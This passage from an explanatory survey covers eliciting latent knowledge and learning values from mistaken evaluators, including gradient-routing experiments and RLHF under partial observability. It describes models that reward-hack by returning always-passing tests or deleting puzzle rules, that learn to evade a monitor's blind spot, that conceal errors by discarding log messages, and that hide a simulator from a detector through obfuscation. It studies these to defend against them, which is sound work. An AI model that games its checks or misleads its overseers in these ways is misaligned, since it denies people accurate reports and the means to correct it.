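A simulator has to contain the evaluator's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate, while a translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor. This suggests penalising complexity, for example by stopping training early or using weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero. Developers could also train a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only locates diamonds could be very small, while a simulator might still need most of the evaluator's model to answer that one question.

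The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the evaluator, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator's complexity has no obvious upper limit. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, but gets longer if it uses molecules, then atoms, then fields. They admit that the example isn't realistic, but think other mismatches between the predictor's and the evaluator's models of the world could have the same effect.

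#### Computation time

Developers could instead penalise the time the reporter takes. To answer even one question, a simulator has to work out everything the evaluator would infer from the video, while a translator may be able to look up the answer. A large predictor is again a problem, because checking even a small fraction of, say, 10¹³ variables is slow. But the translator can now benefit from reusing the difficult inference the predictor has already done, so its advantage may grow as the predictor does.

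For this to work, the training questions must be hard enough that reuse saves time. If the evaluator's reasoning about them is easy to reproduce, the simulator needs only a modest, constant amount of computation, and training can still select it. Harder questions don't always help. An encrypted message on the video would be prohibitively hard for the simulator to decode, but the translator might fail on it too. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, because they can't rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage.

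#### Downstream variables

The predictor computes the diamond's location as a step towards predicting what the camera will show. A translator therefore needs only the values computed up to that step, while a simulator needs the finished video. Developers could penalise a reporter according to how much computation the predictor needed to produce the values that the reporter reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the earliest inputs and repeat the predictor's work.

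Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "No, the diamond isn't there" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator can answer only after the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip, because that determines what the evaluator believes.

A more careful thief reverses this order. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, the evaluator is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter can therefore save time by stopping when it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that the evaluator will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours a reporter that misses the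 theft.

#### Checking against other predictors and other inputs

A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. If someone rearranged the predictor's internal variables, the translator's answers would become gibberish, while a simulator would still work as long as it could find the video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. The counterexample is a simulator that memorises a description of its own predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other. This requires little extra information if the predictor is large but simple to describe, such as a simulation in which a huge number of atoms follow the same few laws.

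The final strategy compares answers across cases. In two nearly identical break-ins, the tampering might be obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks suspicious. But a more elaborate simulator could also pass the consistency checks, and if the checks depend mostly on what people find consistent, simulating may still be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues call their argument here far from conclusive.

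### Proposals from the 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose something better, and in early 2022 it received 197 proposals. It awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them and honourable mentions worth $1,000 each to another 24.

#### Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state

A simulator's answers don't depend on anything the evaluator couldn't see, so several contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict from outside or change when the predictor's internal state changes.

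A simulator can collect this reward without reporting anything about the diamond. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 95% sure that the diamond was there. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to roll a 20-sided die, answering "No" on a 1 and "Yes" on anything else. Its answers then depend on the internal state and match what the person would consider plausible, but they have no connection with where the diamond is. This version of the simulator needs little more complexity or time than the original.

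A better proposal rewards the reporter for answers that are useful to a second AI, which usually has to guess the predictor's internal values from them. Random answers wouldn't help much if the second AI couldn't work backwards from them with little computation. But a reporter could hide information in its wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Contestants suggested removing variation in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The Center replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, would still be loosely constrained, and that a reporter could encode information in its answers about them. Developers could leave out questions about the moon, but in cases of possible tampering, what people can see may only loosely constrain even whether tampering occurred. The Center considered this a further pessimistic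 assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

#### Training the reporter to be "mind-blind"

One contestant proposed mind-blindness, a method meant to stop the reporter from simulating a person. Developers first train a separate network to predict what a person would believe and how they would explain it. They then train a detector to predict that network's internal activity from the reporter's, and train the reporter to answer correctly while making the detector fail. The hope is that, although a reporter can easily give misleading answers, it is much harder for it to simulate a person without leaving signs in its internal activity.

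The Center objected that obfuscation could defeat proposals of this type. Cryptographers study ways to scramble a program so that it gives the same outputs but reveals almost nothing else about how it works. A reporter could contain a simulator scrambled this way, or less thoroughly but still enough to defeat the detector. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator.

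It isn't clear that ordinary training would find a scrambled simulator, but the proposal rewards any reporter whose simulation this detector misses. The detector also can't reject a reporter just for containing information about people, since an honest reporter needs to represent what they mean by "diamond" and may have to answer questions about what a guard believes.

#### Making the predictor think through a human model

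Another proposal gives the AI a practical reason to translate honestly. Developers start with a fixed simulation of a person's reasoning and make the predictor use it for part of its work:

1. The predictor thinks for a third of the available time.
2. An encoder translates its conclusions into the simulated person's concepts.
3. The simulated person thinks for another third.
4. A decoder translates the result back, and the predictor finishes its forecast of the video.

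The reporter answers questions by reading the simulated person's beliefs after a final translation. If the encoder only worked out what the person would conclude from the video, the simulated person would add nothing new in the middle third, and the forecast would be worse. Developers could also vary that stage's length and timing so that the encoder can't use one translation for forecasting and another for answering questions.

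However, honest translation may not be the best way to use the simulated person. The Center describes an encoder that makes the person imagine a computer in the corner of the room running a calculation the predictor needs. Working out what the computer will display helps the forecast, but the person's resulting beliefs have almost nothing to do with the vault. Another encoder could show the person pictures from imaginary extra cameras. This would be accurate in training but could fail later if a thief's plan would have fooled those cameras too.

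#### Preserving honesty as the predictor grows

Some contestants proposed training a sequence of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. A translator may be the simplest reporter for the first predictor, and updating it slightly should then be easier than replacing it with a simulator. The Center notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that systems which become honest early in training will stay honest.

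This could fail if the predictor acquires a completely new way of representing the world. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A predictor might first track single cells and later learn to track "gliders", which are patterns that travel across the grid. A translator for cells doesn't help much with gliders. It may then be easier to add a simulator for the new part, so that the reporter translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

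### Confining what is learned to part of a network

Researchers have not run the contest's counterexamples as experiments, but they have tested something close to Yudkowsky's idea of collecting unwanted inference in one place. In ordinary training, each example can adjust every parameter of the network. With *gradient routing*, developers choose which parameters each example may adjust. In its simplest form, the update is

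θ ← θ − η(m × g)

where g gives the direction in which changing each parameter would increase the loss, η is the step size, and m is a mask that has a 1 for each parameter the example may change and a 0 for the others. The whole network can still take part in producing the output. After training, developers delete the part that learned from the unwanted examples.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tested this on an agent that moved around a 5×5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted it to go to the diamond, but in most episodes they couldn't see which it reached. The agent could see which squares they were watching. When an agent was penalized for reaching a ghost on a watched square and rewarded for reaching anything else, it learned to avoid ghosts on watched squares and seek nearby ghosts on unwatched ones.

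For the routed version, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent a diamond module and a ghost module. When they could see that the agent had reached a diamond, only the diamond module learned from the episode, and when they could see that it had reached a ghost, only the ghost module did. In all other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they steered the agent with the diamond module alone. This method outperformed the others even when the researchers watched only 1% of squares, and with 5% it performed about as well as the others did with six times as much oversight.

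The labels in this experiment were sometimes missing but never wrong. Cloud and colleagues also describe an effect that matters more for the strawberry, which they call *absorption*. If one part of the network learns useful features from labelled examples, those features also help with similar unlabelled examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn them. In a language model, they routed only the word "California" to one internal dimension, and found that words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. If absorption worked for User2's mistakes, designers who recognised a few of the plastic fakes could confine much of what the system learned from the others.

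Later tests found that routing can tolerate missing labels in larger networks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish unlabelled. Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, routing removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering out the labelled stories did, but the model's English was worse. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended a related method to 5 billion parameters, and also found that it removed capabilities far better than filtering when the data was only partly labelled. But these experiments removed subjects such as Spanish and virology, which are much easier to tell apart from the rest of the data than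 a mistaken verdict is from a correct one.

#### A monitor with a blind spot

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the strawberry problem. The monitor in that test makes regular mistakes, as Yudkowsky said a toy version of User2 should.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, where it must reach a target using each given number once. The model returns a solution and a copy of the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes that copy. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detects only the first of these.

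Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the model, called "retain" and "forget". Attempts flagged by the monitor updated only the forget neurons, at double strength, and all other attempts updated both sets. The researchers also trained the retain neurons alone on separate coding problems that don't allow these cheats. At the end, they deleted the forget neurons.

| Training method | Cheating after training |
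|---|---|
| No intervention | always-passing tests in most attempts |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | no always-passing tests, but the rule deleted in about 26% of attempts |
| Both sets of neurons, without routing | about 22% of attempts |
| Routing | almost none of any kind |

A developer who checked the second model with the same monitor could have concluded that it never cheated. Mind-blindness training carries a similar risk, because it also rewards the system for getting past a detector. With routing, the monitor decides only where the model learns and doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. The routed model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating.

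Despite this result, the forget neurons may not have absorbed cheating in general. Before the deletion, the routed model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts. This was already an easy way to earn reward, so training did little to push the model toward the kinds of cheating that the monitor would miss, and those never became common. Similarly, an AI that learned to make crude plastic strawberries during training might never start making better ones.

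Smaller experiments suggest that something else also contributes. In one, a 135-million-parameter model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalty taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. Ward and colleagues ran six such experiments. In some, the routed model kept trying undetectable cheats throughout training, yet deleting the forget neurons still removed most of the cheating. They think absorption may explain this but call their evidence for it weak.

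Another experiment tested routing on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, using recorded attempts. Half of these involved cheating, and the monitor had caught a fifth of those. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, the differences between most methods were too small to be clear. Each method had only one training run, and the monitor's misses were random.

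Routing can fail if what the forget neurons learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. It can also remove useful skills that the forget neurons learned. All the monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules, and Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties backfire. Alex Cloud is an author of all four papers on routing, so other groups have yet to confirm these results.

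For User2's labels, routing is worthwhile only if it limits what the system learns from the fakes the designers miss, because they could relabel the ones they recognise.

### Making the teacher's answers true by reinterpretation

Most of these strategies are meant to exclude a reporter that simulates the evaluator. But a reporter could give the same wrong answers without simulating anyone, if it read the predictor's internal states accurately but matched them to the wrong human concepts.

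In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, which specifies what its words refer to. "The diamond is on the pedestal" might be false if "diamond" refers to the predictor's variable for diamonds, but true if it refers to the variable for eggs. The designers want the first interpretation, but training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, and the predictor can't correct a wrong one.

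Some wrong interpretations would fit the teacher's answers by accident. Suppose the predictor contains a billion unrelated yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no" on any video. About 950 of them would match all the teacher's answers to 20 training questions, but probably none would match all the answers to 50. More data therefore removes most simple coincidences, although the reporter could also combine variables in a vast number of ways.

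More data doesn't rule out an interpretation that fits for a systematic reason. If the predictor already models the people watching the video, the reporter could translate "the diamond is there" as the predictor's variable for "the watcher thinks the diamond is there". The reporter would not be simulating a person, so a penalty for doing so might not prevent this. If the teacher made learnable mistakes, this translation would also fit the labels better than the intended one.

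A reporter might even construct a new interpretation for each question. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular predictor's variables can supply one, but a large network has many variables to build it from. To handle new cases, the reporter would still need to anticipate the teacher's answers, and it's unclear whether it could do this without simulating the teacher.

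One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on the work of researchers who study the insides of neural networks. They would say what particular parts of the predictor represent, and trace each concept from the point in training where it first appears. The reporter would then have to use the predictor's structure rather than freely assign meanings to it. But it would still learn from human answers, so if the researchers regularly misread some part of the network, the reporter could learn the same mistake.

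## Inferring values with a model of the evaluator's beliefs

The strategies so far mostly try to keep the evaluator's psychology out of what a system learns. Designers could instead model that psychology explicitly. If they knew that User2 mistook a plastic strawberry for a real one when she pressed the button for it, they could count the press as evidence that she wants strawberries rather than plastic.

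This requires a human belief model, which would help in cases like the robot hand mentioned earlier. In that 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that takes this feedback at face value learns that people like to see a hand in front of a ball, whereas one that models what the evaluators thought they saw could learn that people like grasping, even from a video that contains no grasp.

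### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what can go wrong without such a model. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a system trains towards the ones they prefer. The standard theory assumes that the person sees everything the system did, and prefers one course of events s to another, s′, with probability

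σ(β (G(s) − G(s′)))

G(s) is the *return*, the total value to the person of everything that happened in s. The function σ turns a difference into a probability, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With enough comparisons, these probabilities determine G up to a constant that doesn't affect what the system should do.

In Lang and colleagues' version, the evaluator sees only some observations o, such as a log file. She forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each course of events is, and compares the returns she expects:

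G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all courses of events s

If developers ignore this and apply RLHF as usual, it learns G_obs in place of G, and the system trains to produce whatever looks best to her. Lang and colleagues define two resulting failures by comparison with the policy that would really be best:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the evaluator overestimates the return by more than she would with the best policy, and the system looks better to her than the best policy would.
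- **Overjustification**: the evaluator underestimates the return by less than she would with the best policy, but the true return is lower.

They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same sequence of events always produces the same observations.

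#### An assistant that hides its errors

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. It can also add a short command that discards error messages.

Suppose installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Half of all attempts fail. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there (worth 1) or that it hid a failure (worth −5), so she values what she sees at the average, −2.

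| What the assistant does | True average return | Average return as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best because a hidden failure seems worth −2 when it is really worth −5, which is deceptive inflation. In a simulation with the same success rate and level of suspicion, RLHF learned to hide the errors. With these values, logging would look better only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a log without CUDA meant a hidden failure.

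More suspicion can also cause a problem, called overjustification. Suppose only 10% of attempts to install CUDA succeed, and she is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but she values that at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. The assistant then attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, mainly because the error message shows her it is hiding nothing.

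The problem would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, because her estimates would then be right on average. But training changes the assistant's behavior, so she would have to keep updating her knowledge of it.

#### Giving the algorithm her beliefs

Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's beliefs, and it searched for a return function that explained her choices given what she thought had happened. They tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings, two involving CUDA and two involving a Python package. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The belief-aware version found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

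In the remaining setting, which had the same success rate and level of suspicion as in the table, the belief-aware version still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, her feedback fits a value of 11 for each just as well as it fits 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with error messages switched off. A system that inferred the second pair of values would always switch off the messages.

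They also describe a case where some of the return functions that fit the feedback would lead to even worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. So even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Separating what she believes from what she wants

It is unrealistic to expect an evaluator to assign a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe her beliefs using *features*, which are high-level properties such as "the hand grasped the ball". Their theory uses three lists of numbers, each with one entry per feature:

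- λ(ξ) is how far each feature was actually present in the course of events ξ.
- ε(o) is how far the evaluator believes each feature was present, after observing o.
- R, the *reward object*, is how much she values each feature.

The true return and her feedback are then

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

feedback(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

The angle brackets mean an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. R is the same in both equations. The evaluator may be wrong about what happened, but she applies her real values to whatever she thinks happened.

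#### A worked example with the robot hand

An invented version of the robot hand example has two features, "ball grasped" and "table scratched", each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The designers want to find R = (r₁, r₂).

In the first video, the hand misses the ball and scratches the table behind it, where the camera can't see. The actual features are (0, 1). The evaluator thinks the hand has grasped the ball and left the table alone, which is (1, 0), and she gives the video a rating of 1. The designers know what she believed, so they can write

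1 × r₁ + 0 × r₂ = 1

This fixes r₁ at 1 but leaves r₂ unknown. A scratch might be harmless, terrible or even welcome.

In the second video, the hand grasps the ball and scratches the table in full view. The evaluator correctly believes (1, 1) and rates the video −2. This means r₁ + r₂ = −2, so r₂ = −3.

If the designers instead assumed she saw everything correctly, they would match her first rating to the actual features (0, 1) and get r₂ = 1. The second rating would then give r₁ = −3.

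| What happens | Features | True return | Return if designers assume she saw correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean grasp | (1, 0) | 1 | −3 |
| Scratch without a grasp | (0, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| Grasp and scratch | (1, 1) | −2 | −2 |

The two values are the wrong way round. They reproduce both of her ratings perfectly, but a robot trained on them would scratch the table and avoid the ball. Collecting more ratings of similar videos would not reveal the mistake.

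#### Ambiguity and completeness

Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* to mean whatever the feedback leaves undetermined about the return function, even when the belief model is known. Any change to R that would leave every rating the same is part of this ambiguity. After the first video, the designers could add any amount to r₂ without affecting the evaluator's rating, so they don't know the return of any course of events that includes a scratch. After the second video, any change to either value would alter at least one rating, so no ambiguity remains.

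A belief model is *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. This is guaranteed if the designers can build the actual features of every possible course of events by adding and subtracting multiples of the features she believed events had. Here, (0, 1) is (1, 1) minus (1, 0), so they can calculate the value of a scratch without a grasp even though she never thought she saw one.

This works only if her beliefs vary, though they can be inaccurate. The designers can infer the value of a grasp from the first video only because she was mistaken about it. If she never noticed a scratch, they could learn nothing about r₂, even from thousands of ratings.

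Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who reviews computer code and misses a security vulnerability. If she never notices any vulnerabilities, her feedback fits a return function that rewards them just as well as one that penalises them. The ambiguity disappears when the designers add one piece of code in which she does notice a vulnerability, even though she still misses the other. The method therefore requires the evaluator to catch each kind of problem at least sometimes, but not every instance.

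Knowledge about the evaluator's values can replace some of the feedback. If the designers already knew that the evaluator considers a scratch three times as bad as a grasp is good, they could work out both values from the first rating alone.

#### Using a belief model that isn't exact

In practice, designers don't have a list of the features that matter to the evaluator. Lang and Forré show that designers may be able to use a belief model different from hers, provided it *covers* hers. A model covers hers if, for any values she might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and the feedback she would give.

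For example, suppose the designers' model has separate features for grasping the ball with the fingertips and with the palm, while the evaluator thinks only about whether the hand has the ball. The designers' model still covers the evaluator's model, because it can represent her values by giving both grasps the same value.

The extra detail makes the model harder to complete. If the evaluator has rated only fingertip grasps, the designers' model leaves the value of a palm grasp undetermined, unless they also assume the two grasps have equal value. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own model, and that a covering model with no ambiguity gives the correct return function.

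A model with a single feature called "goodness" could represent any evaluator. But to specify that model, designers would need to know how good each course of events is, which is what they are trying to find out. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the values themselves.

### Building the belief model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, which is a large network, such as a language model, trained on very broad data. The procedure would have four steps:

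1. The model reads what the evaluator saw, in a way that makes its internal activity resemble her beliefs.
2. Designers fit a linear probe that predicts her ratings from this activity. The probe's weights play the role of R.
3. A capable version of the model reads the complete record of what happened.
4. Designers apply the same probe to this second set of activity, and use the result as the return when they train the AI.

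Nobody would have to write down the evaluator's features. The proposal relies on research that found many human concepts represented as directions in a network's internal activity. If the evaluator's concepts are among these, a linear probe should be able to identify them.

The first step is the hardest, but if the evaluator lacks only information, such as a view of the back of the table, designers can give the model the same video she saw. The rest of the method closely resembles ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model receives only what the evaluator observed.

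If the evaluator also lacks the ability to interpret what she sees, the model has to reproduce her misunderstandings too. One option is to use a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". Another is to use an earlier, less capable checkpoint, which might have similar blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal activity, since researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity that a statement is false even while the model asserts it. More encouragingly, Binz and colleagues trained a model to predict people's behaviour in experiments and found that its internal activity could predict people's brain activity in the same task.

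Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. They call for experiments and suggest using simulated evaluators. Researchers would know these evaluators' features and beliefs exactly, so they could calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether the results match.

The probe could also reintroduce the evaluator predicate. Suppose the model's activity represents both "ball grasped" and "a viewer would approve of this". When the model imitates the evaluator, the two features always agree, (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the probe can predict her ratings from either one. On the complete record, a hand in front of the ball but not grasping it is represented as (0, 1), and a probe that uses approval gives it the highest rating. In Lang and Forré's terms, this is ambiguity, because no combination of (1, 1) and (0, 0) produces (0, 1). Designers could exclude features about approval, but would first have to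 identify those features in the model's activity.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

In all these examples, the designers had the belief model before they interpreted the feedback. It would be more convenient if the system could learn both the evaluator's values and her mistakes from her behavior. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano argued that working out what people want would be difficult even with complete information about their behavior.

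Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what she wants and p, the *planner*, is whatever turns her wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases, false beliefs and lapses of attention. If π is her behaviour in every situation, the pair has to satisfy

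p(R) = π

For any R, some planner satisfies this equation. One such planner ignores R and always outputs π. The researchers assume the learner already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

User2's behaviour, for instance, fits all of these accounts:

- She wants nothing, and presses the button out of fixed habit.
- She wants to press the button exactly when she does, and succeeds every time.
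- She wants to avoid pressing the button exactly when she does, and fails every time.
- She wants to press it for strawberries, but some plastic fakes fool her.

People would find the last account by far the most sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour the others. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair (p, R) that generates User2's behaviour must contain nearly as much information as the behaviour, because you can calculate the behaviour from the pair. The first three accounts add only a few lines to a description of her behaviour, so they are close to the minimum length. The sensible account is longer because it also has to specify how she is fooled.

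The sensible account also has an opposite that is about equally simple. It reverses everything she wants and has the planner work against those wants instead of for them. The two changes cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour.

The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the result about R, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely.

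They don't conclude that people's values are unknowable. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or planning that nobody could derive from behaviour alone. A machine would need some of these assumptions too.

### A better predictor with worse values

Choosing between models of an evaluator by how well they predict her can go wrong, even though developers choose most models this way. An invented set of 100 robot-hand videos shows how. The hand grasps the ball in 50 of them and clearly misses it in 40. In the other 10, it is right in front of the ball but not holding it, and a small gap is visible in 2 of those. The evaluator rates the 50 grasps and the 8 misses without a visible gap as 1, and everything else as 0.

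| Model | What she is supposed to believe | What she is supposed to value | Ratings predicted | Value of a miss with no visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the hand has the ball whenever it is in front of it or holding it | a grasp | 98 | 0 |
| B | exactly what happened | a video with no visible gap | 100 | 1 |
| C | the hand has the ball whenever no gap is visible | a grasp | 100 | 0 |

Model A is slightly wrong about how she perceives the videos but right about what she wants. Model B predicts every rating, but only because it treats her mistake as something she values. If a developer replaced A with B, the predictions would improve, but the robot would learn to hide the gap.

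Model C also predicts every rating, but more videos would not help the developer choose between B and C, because both predict a rating of 1 exactly when no gap is visible. To choose C, the developer has to assume that the evaluator cares about the ball rather than how the video looks. As with the strawberry labels, the best-fitting model can be one that treats the evaluator's errors as part of the target.

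### How much an error in the belief model matters

Any belief model that designers write down will be wrong somewhere. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the evaluator's assumed beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred return function. The constant of proportionality depends on how clearly her beliefs distinguish between the possibilities, and it can be large.

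In the robot-hand example, suppose the belief model puts her belief that the table is scratched 0.05 too low. If she is certain, the model puts her belief at 0.95, and the designers infer a value of −3 / 0.95, or about −3.2, which is close to the correct −3. If she only slightly suspects a scratch, with a belief of 0.1, she rates the video 0.7, because the possible scratch takes 0.3 off the value of the grasp. The model puts her belief at 0.05, so the designers infer −0.3 / 0.05 = −6, twice the correct value. Cases where she feels sure are therefore much more useful than cases where she has only a faint suspicion.

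Results about learning from people's actions are more pessimistic. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed that when actions can vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in a model of someone's behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred values. This doesn't contradict the result of Lang and colleagues, which concerns comparisons, assumes no ambiguity and allows a large constant. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a result by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Some of those reward functions may still lead to good behaviour. For example, the common assumption that people choose better options more often can identify the best policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other.

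Collecting more feedback doesn't correct a wrong model either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) shows this for a related problem, in which the learner has to estimate hidden facts about the world before it can interpret people's preferences. The paper's bound on the error in the inferred reward has one part that shrinks as people make more comparisons, and another that depends on the accuracy of the learner's model and that more comparisons don't reduce. The beliefs in this analysis are the learner's, not the evaluator's, but the robot-hand example has the same problem. If the designers assume that the evaluator saw the first video correctly, they would infer the wrong values even from a million ratings.

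### Which assumptions help

Lang and Forré avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making strong assumptions about the evaluator. They assume that she gives high ratings to what she likes, which rules out the reversed account of her values. They also assume that she applies her values consistently to what she believes, and that the designers know or can cover those beliefs. The first two assumptions seem reasonable for a person trying to give honest feedback. The third is much harder to meet, especially when the AI does things that few people understand.

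Designers can replace some of these assumptions with data in which they already know what the person wants. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. For the robot hand, designers might tell some evaluators to give 1 point for a grasp and take off 3 for a scratch, then show them simulated videos where the designers know what happened. The network could learn from these examples that a rating of 1 sometimes follows a miss, and use this to interpret ratings from evaluators whose values nobody has specified.

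Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, their method makes the best inference the behaviour allows. The method also scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark for learning from people who act suboptimally. The behaviour can contain any kind of mistake, but the relation between rewards and behaviour must be the same in training and in use. An AI that finds a new way to fool people breaks this condition, because the training examples contain no ratings from people fooled in that way.

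Designers could also measure beliefs more directly by asking the evaluator whether she thinks the hand is holding the ball and whether she noticed any damage to the table. Her answers would give them ε(o) for those two features without any theory of her eyesight, but this works only for features that somebody thought to ask about. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many ratings based on partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few based on full information, which are harder to collect. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI about what it did. That would reduce the need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but the designers would then need a way to get honest answers from the AI, which is the problem the reporter in the vault was meant to solve.

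## Testing which concept was learned

A developer who has improved the labels or constrained the learner still has to find out which concept the system learned. The target concept and the evaluator predicate give the same answer in most cases, so the developer can tell them apart only by testing cases where their answers differ.

### An invented test with 10,000 cases

Suppose User2 labels 10,000 new objects and gets 200 of them wrong. The testers know which 200, because somebody cut every object open afterwards. They then give the same objects to an evaluation simulator, to a system that always reports the truth, and to the model they have trained:

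| System | Matches User2's labels | Matches the truth | Sides with the truth in the 200 disagreement cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation simulator | 10,000 (100%) | 9,800 (98%) | 0 |
| Truth-tracker | 9,800 (98%) | 10,000 (100%) | 200 |
| Trained model | 9,810 (98.1%) | 9,990 (99.9%) | 190 |

As with the held-out data earlier, scoring by User2's labels ranks the systems in the wrong order. Scoring by the truth ranks them correctly, but the simulator's 98% still looks good even though it gets none of the 200 disagreement cases right.

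The trained model's answers match the truth in 95% of the 200 disagreement cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. If the testers had found only 10 such cases and the model had got them all right, the interval would be about 72% to 100%.

These intervals apply only to new cases of the same kind. Suppose 190 of the 200 objects were plastic strawberries and 10 were wax ones. A model that recognises plastic but accepts every wax strawberry would also score 190. Testers should therefore report the result for each kind of mistake separately.

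Finding disagreement cases by checking objects at random is slow, because only one object in 50 is such a case. Testers can make their own fakes instead, but then they test only for mistakes they have already thought of.

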